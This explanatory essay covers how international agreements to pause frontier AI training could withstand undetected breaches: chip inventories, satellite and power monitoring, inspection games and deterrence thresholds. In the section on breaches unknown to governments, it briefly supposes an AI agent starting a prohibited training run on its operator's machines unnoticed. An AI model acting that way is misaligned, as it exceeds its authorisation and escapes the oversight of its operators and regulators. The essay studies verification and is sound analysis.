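# How agreements limiting AI can withstand breaches that go undetected

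## AI agreements and the problem of unseen breach

States that worry about where AI is heading could agree to limit its development. Suppose two of them, A and B, agree to pause all large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. Both stop their biggest runs and let inspectors into their known data centres. Three months later, A starts a new run in an undeclared data centre inside a hillside. B doesn't know and keeps its own laboratories idle. The run may continue for a year or more, improving A's models while B's stay the same.

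A pact like this is a restraint agreement, in which the parties promise not to do something they could do. A breach is a failure to do what the agreement requires, so A's run is a breach from its first day, whether or not anyone notices. The whole hillside programme is a covert project, meaning a prohibited AI programme that one party hides from the others.

### What the parties would limit, and how they would check

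An agreement can limit AI development by capping training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expect catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, has drafted a treaty with such a cap. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the parties would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and submit it to monitoring, and they could not train above 10²⁴ FLOP at all. That ceiling is low, since by 2025 developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

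B cannot count A's operations from outside, but it has a better chance of tracking AI chips, the specialised processors that perform huge numbers of these operations at once. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that TSMC needs. MIRI's draft therefore limits hardware too. Anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move it into a monitored facility.

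A rough calculation shows how the two limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while a thousand would need about a month. So a state that wants to break the training limit quickly needs a sizeable data centre, which the other side can look for. MIRI's draft also restricts research into methods that would make powerful AI much cheaper to train, but a few people could break that rule with only a whiteboard.

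Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, for example by counting chips, reading electricity meters or photographing sites from orbit. Verification means a government's use of that information, and any other evidence, to judge whether the party complies. Close monitoring doesn't guarantee a correct judgement, since B might photograph A's hillside every day and still be wrong about what is inside it.

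Breaches also differ in intent. A university that forgets to register a cluster of 20 chips has breached the MIRI draft, but this is little cause for concern. The dangerous kind of breach is breakout, in which a party tries to gain a decisive lead before the others can respond. The time they have to respond is called the response window. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) argues that this window shrinks as a pause goes on. Both countries keep adding compute while they hold their most capable models at a fixed level, so a party that starts behind takes less time to reach that level if it cheats in the third year than if it cheats in the first.

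### The course of a breach

The hillside case illustrates the stages of a breach. The breach starts in month 3 of the pause, when A begins to train. The first evidence might come in month 11, when an analyst in B notices that a substation near the hill carries far more power than the local town could use. The eight months in between are the detection delay.

B has to find out who is using the power as well as what it is for, because a company hiding from A's government would look much the same from orbit as a government project. MIRI's draft forbids a state to carry out such training or to permit it on its territory, so A might be at fault either way. B would still want to treat a rogue company differently from a government.

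B's leaders then reach a decision. They might accuse A, wait for better evidence, restart their own training or request what arms-control treaties call a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspect site at short notice. Their response also takes time, because idle laboratories do not reach full speed in a week. Gan's model allows for this by subtracting an implementation delay from the time the cheating country needs to catch up. The last stage is repair or exit. Either A shuts the hall, accounts for what it trained there and accepts closer checks, or one side leaves the agreement.

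All of this has to happen within the response window, which opens when the breach starts, not when B first hears of it. If A's lead becomes decisive after a year of secret training, B in this example has four months left to attribute the breach, decide what to do and respond.

### Who knows what

"Undetected" can describe quite different situations, depending on who has which evidence.

| Condition | What people outside A know | What B can do |
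|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Nobody has any sign of the run | Rely on precautions that it took against cheating in general |
| Suspected | B has signs, such as the power use, that also fit an innocent explanation | Look harder, ask questions, request an inspection |
| Known privately to one government | B's intelligence service is sure, but cannot reveal its source | Act quietly, or accuse A without showing the evidence |
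| Publicly proved | Other states can examine the evidence and reach the same view | Respond openly and ask others to join in |

A breach can skip rows in this table. For example, a whistleblower with documents can take it from unseen to proved in an afternoon. Evidence may also raise suspicion when there was no breach, and an agreement that lasts for years will probably produce some of these false alarms.

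Private knowledge of a breach causes the most confusion. If only B knows about A's breach, other states cannot distinguish it from one that nobody has detected, and A itself may believe that its secret is safe. B may have good reasons to stay silent, since an open accusation could expose an agent or show A which of its communications B can read. MIRI's draft includes a provision that is meant to reduce these risks. One division of its technical body would collect findings from member states, guard them against unauthorised access and conceal the identity of anonymous sources. It is unclear whether an intelligence service would trust such a body with its best material.

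### Why secrecy is a problem for any agreement

Rivals often keep an agreement because each expects that cheating would lead the other to abandon it. That expectation does not deter a rival that is confident its cheating will never be discovered, because the other side cannot retaliate for a breach it has not noticed.

The people who design an agreement therefore need another source of protection. They can try to deter the breach by making discovery likely enough, and its consequences bad enough, that A never digs the hall. They do not need to catch every breach, because A decides based on its own estimate of the odds. Gan's condition for a workable pause is that the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. He also needs the threat behind the monitoring to be believable. In his model, a country that discovers a breach in time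 restarts its own development only if recovering its position is worth the added cost and danger, and he assumes that it is.

Deterrence can fail if A is overconfident or expects to win before anyone can react. The agreement's designers can also limit the harm a breach does while it stays hidden, so that B can still defend its interests when it finds out. These precautions work even if B never discovers the breach, but B pays for them every year, even when A is honest. Finally, the two sides can agree, while still on good terms, on a procedure for dealing with a breach once it is discovered, though this is worth little if the discovery comes after a successful breakout.

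An agreement can survive by staying legally in force or by continuing to restrain the parties, meaning that they hold back because of it. A treaty stays in force until the parties end or leave it by a legally recognised route, so a secret breach does not change its legal status. The breach does change whether the treaty still restrains anyone. From month 3 of the example, the pause is in force but restrains only B, which is worse for B than having no agreement. States have been in this position before, as when the Soviet Union continued a secret biological weapons programme for years after the convention banning such weapons came into force in 1975. Conversely, two governments may hold back for years because of an understanding that is not legally binding, as long as each sees an advantage in it.

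### Where things stand in December 2026

No known international agreement limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two statements, reprinted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, whereas MIRI and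 most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds human ability. Neither statement restricts what either country may build.

The two governments did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country, and that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events. A channel of this kind suits accidents, because a government that has lost control of its software wants the other side to know that it was not an attack. It would help less with a covert project, because the project's owner will not report it and the other side could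 at most use the channel to ask questions.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On his return, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and adds that competition over AI will continue. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in none of the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone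 would monitor compliance. The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI and does not limit its development.

The next round of the dialogue was due the same month. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date of the talks as the 27th. It is unconfirmed whether the two teams met that day and, if they did, what they agreed.

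Few specialists expected much more. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He said this before the Shenzhen meeting, and the guardrails Trump announced afterwards are too vague to be evidence for or against his prediction.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which the Associated Press reported as a promise by the firms to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no other state is a party. A company that secretly broke it would wrong no foreign government, and China would have no right to ask for an inspection. A binding agreement between states would give each of them a legal claim on the others' conduct.

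### Two proposals

Only proposals show what such an agreement might contain. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty between the United States and China that other countries would join later. An Executive Council of the two founders would decide by unanimity, while a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, supervise permitted training runs and police the limits on research. Other articles cover withdrawal and responses to violations. The Council would have to approve challenge inspections, which raises the question of whether an accused founder could block an inspection of itself.

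MIRI does not expect governments to sign this agreement right away. It sketches a path in which the two countries first make simple joint commitments and track their own hardware, then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits that each can verify. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second step. The two countries still do not notify each other of training runs, which would let each learn something about the other's development.

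Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute and makes its research transparent. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

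Under both plans, inspectors do their routine work at sites they already know about. A's hall inside the hillside is not one of them, and B's prospects depend first on how long A could keep the inspectors from learning about it.

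## How long a breach could stay hidden

Nobody has run a verification system for AI, so nobody knows how quickly one would find a secret data centre. A's project needs chips, a building, a large and steady supply of electricity, cooling, and people who know how to train big models. All of these leave traces that B could look for, though most of the traces are fainter when the project is smaller.

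B has to establish both that A uses its declared chips as it says and that A has no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet peer-reviewed, describes six "layers" of verification that could help with both: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and his co-authors think that any one of the six, fully developed, could verify compliance for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They also expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

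### Counting the chips

An inventory starts with each party declaring how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this could begin at once, because it requires access but no new technology. Later chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers at known places, since the reply time limits how far away a chip can be. This works only while the key inside each chip stays secret.

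New chips are easier to track than old ones. Production has bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and could halt production at any factory they could not check. China's growing domestic chip industry makes this harder, though it also needs large, conspicuous plants. If the tracking works, A cannot add to its secret stock once the agreement is running, so the hall in the hillside can use only chips that A left out of its first declaration.

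Many chips may be unaccounted for. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could account for most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip is less useful than knowing where it is, and Epoch has identified the facilities housing just 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, although it looked only for large sites.

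An inventory of chips can reveal a breach quickly or not at all, depending on whether A declared the chips. If A removes chips from a declared site, a camera may show it the same day. If A never declared a chip, the inventory won't show it as missing unless somebody finds a sales record that contradicts the declaration.

### Checking what declared chips do

A could also cheat at a site the inspectors know about, by passing off a prohibited training run as permitted work. To guard against this, a data centre can keep a register of everything its chips do and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Inspectors can check the register against data from network taps and power meters. They can also repeat parts of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result.

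This layer could be the quickest, because a gap in the accounts could show up within days of the start of a run, long before the model is finished. But much of the equipment does not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish one kind of work from another if a state tried to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. As a last resort, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

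### Finding sites that nobody declared

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment reveals what the building is. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an observer could see at data centres of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Visible from outside |
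|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd for such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on something the size of a shipping container |

Koopmanschap and Barten base their dividing line of 10,000 H100-equivalents on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below. The sample was small. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that active concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

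Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant load of 10 megawatts is easy to notice in them, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines produce the same pattern. B would also need the utility's cooperation, which A's government can block if it is behind the breach. B can use satellites without anyone's permission, and at best they could reveal the hall while A is still building it. Spies and intercepted messages may reveal what goes on inside a building, but no outsider can estimate how quickly.

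Once B suspects a breach, an inspection can settle the matter in a few days if B knows where to look and A lets the inspectors in. The most intensive inspections of the past stayed at one site. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), a study of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, recommends that AI inspection rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud use, with visits as a backup. It also finds that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a great power as its patron. The problem would be worse in a pact between the United States and China, because the suspect would itself be a great power. The paper proposes that an unusual reading trigger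 a visit automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### People who know

A party that hides a data center still needs staff for it. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The other party could notice if many of these people changed jobs at once or stopped publishing. It could also interview them, or offer protection and money to anyone who reports a violation.

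People can reveal what no sensor can, such as the purpose of a training run. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are also cheap, familiar and ready to use. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. An insider might report a breach within a week, but it might also take ten years for anyone to do so.

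### How many chips could escape

A researcher at MIRI, defending its draft treaty against the charge that China would cheat, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says that nobody knows. One branch of the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario assumes that a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, out of some 200 million in the world.

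The threat is very different at the two ends of the range. Under the earlier assumptions about the H100, 10,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under ten months. With 500,000 chips, A would need six days for 10²⁶ FLOP and about two months for 10²⁷. A would actually take somewhat longer, because chips scattered over many small sites would work together less efficiently. Even so, 10,000 chips, the low end of the guess, would be enough for a serious breach of the treaty as drafted.

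The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to advance slowly, because it would have a tiny share of the computing power that an ordinary frontier programme uses. This slow pace is reassuring if the rest of the world is still developing AI. In the example, B has stopped, so even slow progress opens a gap.

A could also avoid having a large site by spreading training across separate clusters. A MIRI staff member concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the draft treaty dealt inadequately with this kind of training. Scher and Thiergart had already given distributed training as a reason to track chips rather than search for buildings.

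### Research bans and the decay of a fixed limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty's limits on research are much harder to verify than its cap on training. A training run above the cap occupies many chips for days or weeks, but a researcher can test a better algorithm on a machine that looks like any other.

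*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the original papers to estimate how much computing was needed for each of 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came out of experiments on one machine with eight older chips. The MIRI researcher who made the guess about hidden chips reads the same data as showing that about two-thirds of the innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the draft's registration limit. On that reading, chip controls alone would have stopped only about a third of them.

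These estimates probably understate how much computing power the innovations took. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later work of proving that an idea holds up in a large model. But researchers who were short of chips would use them more sparingly, so the innovations may have been possible with less. The requirements are also rising. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s, and chip limits might then begin to slow research.

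*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a research ban, prioritised by informal judgements of cost and benefit. MIRI has suggested placing auditors inside former AI laboratories, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. It has also proposed requiring anyone training above 10²² FLOP to submit their code so inspectors can check it against a list of approved methods. A covert team could then still invent a new method, but could not test it at scale on monitored chips. Watching a few hundred key researchers may also be feasible, but becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

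If some people evade the ban, the limit on training also becomes less effective. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train when the agreement begins would take about 1,100 after two years and 370 after three. A project that satellites would probably have spotted at the start could then run in a building that looks like a supermarket.

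Hidden chips wear out, which helps B, but not enough. If a tenth of A's secret stock failed every year while its algorithms became three times as efficient, the remaining chips could still do 2.7 times as much each year as the year before. The factor of three comes from a period of open, well-funded research, and a ban that worked even moderately well would reduce it. The parties could also keep lowering the limit, but then they would have to find smaller and smaller facilities. A limit on training also doesn't cover every way of making a model more capable. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a model can gain new abilities by using more computation when it answers a question, without a new training run.

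### Adding the layers together

Several weak layers of detection can make a fairly strong system. Suppose B has three layers, with chances of 20, 15 and 10 per cent of detecting A's hall in any one year. These numbers are invented because no real ones are available. If the layers fail independently, the probability that all three miss the hall in a given year is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.612, so B has a 39 per cent chance of catching the breach that year. The probability that the breach stays hidden for three years is 0.612³, or 23 per cent. If the risk of discovery is constant, half of all such breaches are discovered within about 17 months.

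Detection may still come too late for B. If A's lead becomes decisive after a year, as in the earlier example, there is a 61 per cent chance that the project will still be secret then. But the 39 per cent chance of detection within the year may be enough to deter A, depending on what it stands to gain and lose.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the detection methods are independent of each other. A small, loyal staff makes whistleblowing, interviews and human spying all less effective, and a small building does the same to satellites and power monitoring. The table shows how much this can affect the result.

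| Assumption | Caught in the first year | Still hidden after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The three layers fail independently | 39% | 23% |
| One deception defeats the two stronger layers | 10% | 73% |
| Half of possible projects can defeat all three layers; against the other half, each layer works twice as well | 33% | 52% |

The last row shows the problem that is easiest to miss. Anyone who tested each layer separately for a year would still measure 20, 15 and 10 per cent, and the combined rate for the first year drops only from 39 to 33 per cent. But further years of searching find almost nothing, because B catches the badly hidden projects early and cannot detect the ones that remain.

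This also changes what B should conclude when it finds nothing. Suppose B initially thought A was as likely to cheat as not. Ignoring false alarms, three years without a finding should lower B's estimate of the chance of a hidden project to about 19 per cent if the layers are independent, but only to 34 per cent in the last case. So B gains more from adding a layer that relies on a different kind of evidence, such as factory records alongside informants, than from improving one that A may already know how to defeat.

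### Why B cannot simply ask for more

Most of these layers would work better if A let B see more, but A might refuse even if it is honest. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an agreement has to give the monitoring side a good enough chance of catching a violation without giving it a large military advantage. Inspectors who come to count chips may also recruit a source or learn how to attack the site.

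In their model, a state that opens itself to monitoring makes its rival more likely to detect secret arming, but also worsens its own prospects in any later conflict. If those prospects fall quickly enough as access increases, no level of access satisfies both sides. Too little access leaves the rival unsure whether the state is secretly arming, while too much tempts the rival to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. The two states then go on arming, even though a deal would leave both better off.

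Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. By their account, it had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them as the only way to be sure that Germany was complying. The most successful agreement of that period limited the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. So if A turns inspectors away from the hillside, the refusal is weaker evidence of a breach than B might think.

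The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in work that Daley draws on, single out two properties of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to tell apart. The other is integration, or how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. If it is widely used, a close inspection reveals more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, which helps explain why states accept inspectors in their nuclear plants. By the late 1970s, space technology was both hard to distinguish and widely used, and American and Soviet attempts to ban anti-satellite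 weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems too, and they are pessimistic about controlling it. Their argument is strongest for military AI systems, where an inspector would have to look inside the software to learn what it is for. Checking a cap on training is simpler, because the inspector needs to know only how much computing went into a model, regardless of who plans to use it. Integration is still a serious obstacle, because the data centre that trains a model may also serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency. Daley accordingly treats large computing clusters as an intermediate case between missile silos, which are easy to identify from outside, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can brew beer or grow a pathogen.

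Better monitoring tools do not necessarily make agreements easier to reach. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that improved satellites do, because the monitoring state would collect the images anyway and the monitored state gives up nothing extra. But when a tool needs the monitored state's consent, that state has to know what the tool can record and what it did record. This becomes harder to guarantee as software extracts more from the same data.

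Daley goes further and argues that in AI these problems make one another worse. If A fears what B could infer from its records of chip use, A hands over fewer of them. B is then less sure that A is complying, and opponents of the agreement in B can cite that doubt to call for stricter checks. Stricter checks would give B more access, which increases A's fear of spying. Advances in AI speed up this cycle because software that can detect a prohibited run can also reveal, from the same records, how a laboratory schedules its experiments or where a country's computing capacity is fragile.

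He draws a comparison with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

### Checking without seeing everything

The best answer to this argument is a system that lets B learn whether A is complying but very little else. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, outlines one version. Governments would install special-purpose verification devices in each other's data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked and trusted. The devices would collect evidence about what the chips had done, and the shared centre would test it against the rules. B would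 receive the result without seeing the model, the data or the code.

This would weaken the link between transparency and exposure that Coe and Vaynman's argument depends on. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think that one type of secure monitoring device, which could be fitted to existing chips, might take less than two years to design and test.

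Daley also wants the inspected state to be able to confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on, which he calls filterability. He is less confident that anyone can achieve it. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system would withstand a hostile intelligence service. Both sides would also have to trust the hardware and whoever manufactures it.

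Even a perfect system of this kind would monitor only the chips connected to it. It could show that A was using its declared data centres as agreed, and it might persuade A to declare more of them, since declaring them would reveal fewer secrets. B would still depend on inventories, satellites, informants and luck to find the undeclared data centre in the hillside, and intelligence agencies will keep looking for military secrets whatever the treaty's devices can record.

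### Breaches the government does not know about

A rogue company might also have carried out the run without the knowledge of A's government. Or an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, might have started it on its operator's machines without anyone at the company noticing.

Some layers then become misleading. A's officials can pass any interview or lie detector test because they sincerely believe their country is complying. B's spies in the ministries hear nothing suspicious, which B may wrongly take as evidence that there is no breach. The layers closest to the hardware remain more useful. An agent running on declared chips would leave unexplained chip-hours in the register, whoever was responsible for it. A's regulators can use many of the same tools on domestic companies and, unlike B, they can search premises and seize records.

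Even after someone notices a breach, they may not report it immediately. A company that finds an unauthorised training run will want to understand it first, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing until then. The 2026 intrusion into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was also disclosed only after a delay. Any such delay in disclosing a prohibited training run would use up part of B's response window. A's government might first hear of the run from B, and would then have to persuade B that it had not known.

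## How much detection is needed to deter a secret breach

Before A digs its hall, its leaders will weigh what they could gain from it against what they would lose if B found out. Game theorists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to stop another party from breaking a rule which that party has some reason to break.

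### The simplest inspection game

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a version for arms control. Set the value of compliance to A at zero. If A cheats and B fails to detect it, A gains g. If B does detect it, A loses L. With a detection probability of p, cheating brings A an average of (1 − p)g − pL. That average is negative, so A does better by complying, whenever

p > g / (g + L)

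If g is 4 and L is 1, B needs a detection probability above 80 per cent. If g is 1 and L is 4, a probability above 20 per cent is enough. Railways can likewise deter fare dodging with few ticket inspectors because the fine is many times the fare. B can make up for weak monitoring with heavy consequences, provided A believes that B would impose them.

B has to estimate g and L as A's leaders see them, and it may get them badly wrong. A government that expects superintelligence to settle every rivalry in its favour has a very large g. One that fears losing control of its own models has a smaller g, and monitoring that the first would ignore might deter it.

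B's three hypothetical detection methods gave it a 39 per cent chance of detecting A's project in the first year. That is more than enough to deter A when g is 1 and L is 4, but far too little when g is 4 and L is 1. Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection that A expects for its own project. In the variant where half of all possible projects could defeat every method, a well-hidden project faces no risk of detection and a badly hidden one faces a 66 per cent risk, which averages to 33 per cent. If A knows which kind it has, that average doesn't predict what A will do.

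Monitoring also burdens B, even if only through false alarms. If B became convinced that A was complying, it would be tempted to stop monitoring, and A could then cheat safely. Avenhaus's remedy is for B to announce its inspection policy credibly and keep to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out such a policy for an inspector with a limited number of visits that the other side can count. Suppose B may make one visit in two years, and A would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. B should visit in the first year with probability one-third. A can then cheat in the first year, with a two-thirds chance of success, or wait and cheat in the second year only if B has already used its visit, which has a one-third chance of happening. Both plans have the same average return. If B commits itself to these odds, A complies as long as B still has its visit.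 Once B has used it, A can cheat without risking inspection, so a treaty with a quota of challenge inspections should renew the quota before it runs out.

### Detection that comes too late

Finding the breach does B little good if A has already won. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, aims to deter cheating "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus and Krieger note in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that a model can represent the need for early detection either by counting how long a violation lasts before it is detected or by setting a deadline for detecting it.

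If the gain from cheating builds up steadily, a single extra check greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter it. In one of Avenhaus's examples, a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any breach. With no other checks, the penalty has to exceed a whole year's gain. His formulas imply that adding one infallible check at mid-year halves that penalty. If B can make the same check at a random time without A noticing, a penalty worth 37 per cent of a year's gain is enough.

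A model with a deadline fits breakout better, because a decisive lead cannot be reversed. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) models a "critical time", the longest a violation can run before detection comes too late to serve the agreement's purpose. In an AI agreement, the critical time is the response window, and p in the simple rule becomes the probability of detection within that window. If A's lead becomes decisive after 12 months, a system that reliably detects covert projects, but only in the thirteenth month, would not deter A.

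### How quickly the cheat catches up

Gan derives this deadline from how fast a cheating country could catch up, using a model published as a preprint in November 2026 and not yet peer-reviewed. In his main example, the cheating country (A) is the follower, six months behind the leader (B) in AI capability.

Before the pause, A advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas and methods that reach it from B. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month, so it adds less as A catches up. At the start, it accounts for 81 per cent of A's progress. A's own research speeds up as A gets more chips and uses better models to help with the work.

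Because diffusion fades, A needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. Suppose for simplicity that A's own research moves it forward at a constant speed a, that the gap is G, and that diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. A draws level after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

If diffusion starts four times as strong as A's own research, this is twice the original lead. The full model, in which research accelerates, also gives 12 months for a six-month lead. But Gan chose his rates of research and diffusion to reproduce that figure, which the AI Futures Project had proposed based on judgement.

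Now suppose both countries pause, so the gap between them stays fixed. If A secretly resumes work while B stays paused, A reaches B's level after 12 months. The main example assumes that B can restart immediately, so B's response window is also 12 months.

### What each country stands to gain

Gan assigns a value to each outcome, the same for both countries.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
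| It advances in secret and the other does not answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

These values come from simpler assumptions. A country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both countries pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

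Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both held back. Monitoring gives B a chance to find A's project in time. If B finds it, B restarts its own project, because racing is worth 1.0 to B and waiting is worth only 0.6. A then also gets 1.0.

A gains 0.7 from an unanswered breakout and loses 1.5 if B finds it in time. Under the simple rule, B needs a 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, chance of timely detection to deter A.

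Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month that a covert project would produce. Findings arrive at random, so the probability of at least one within a window of w months is

1 − exp(−mw)

With a 12-month window, deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate B would wait 31 months on average for its first finding, but the monitoring would still deter A, because A would lose about twice as much from an early finding as it would gain from success. If B's three invented methods were independent, they would produce about 0.041 findings a month at the start of the pause, which is enough to deter A.

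### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

At this threshold, a breakout by A would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. The monitoring makes cheating not worth the risk for a government with the payoffs in the table, but if A cheated anyway, B would probably lose.

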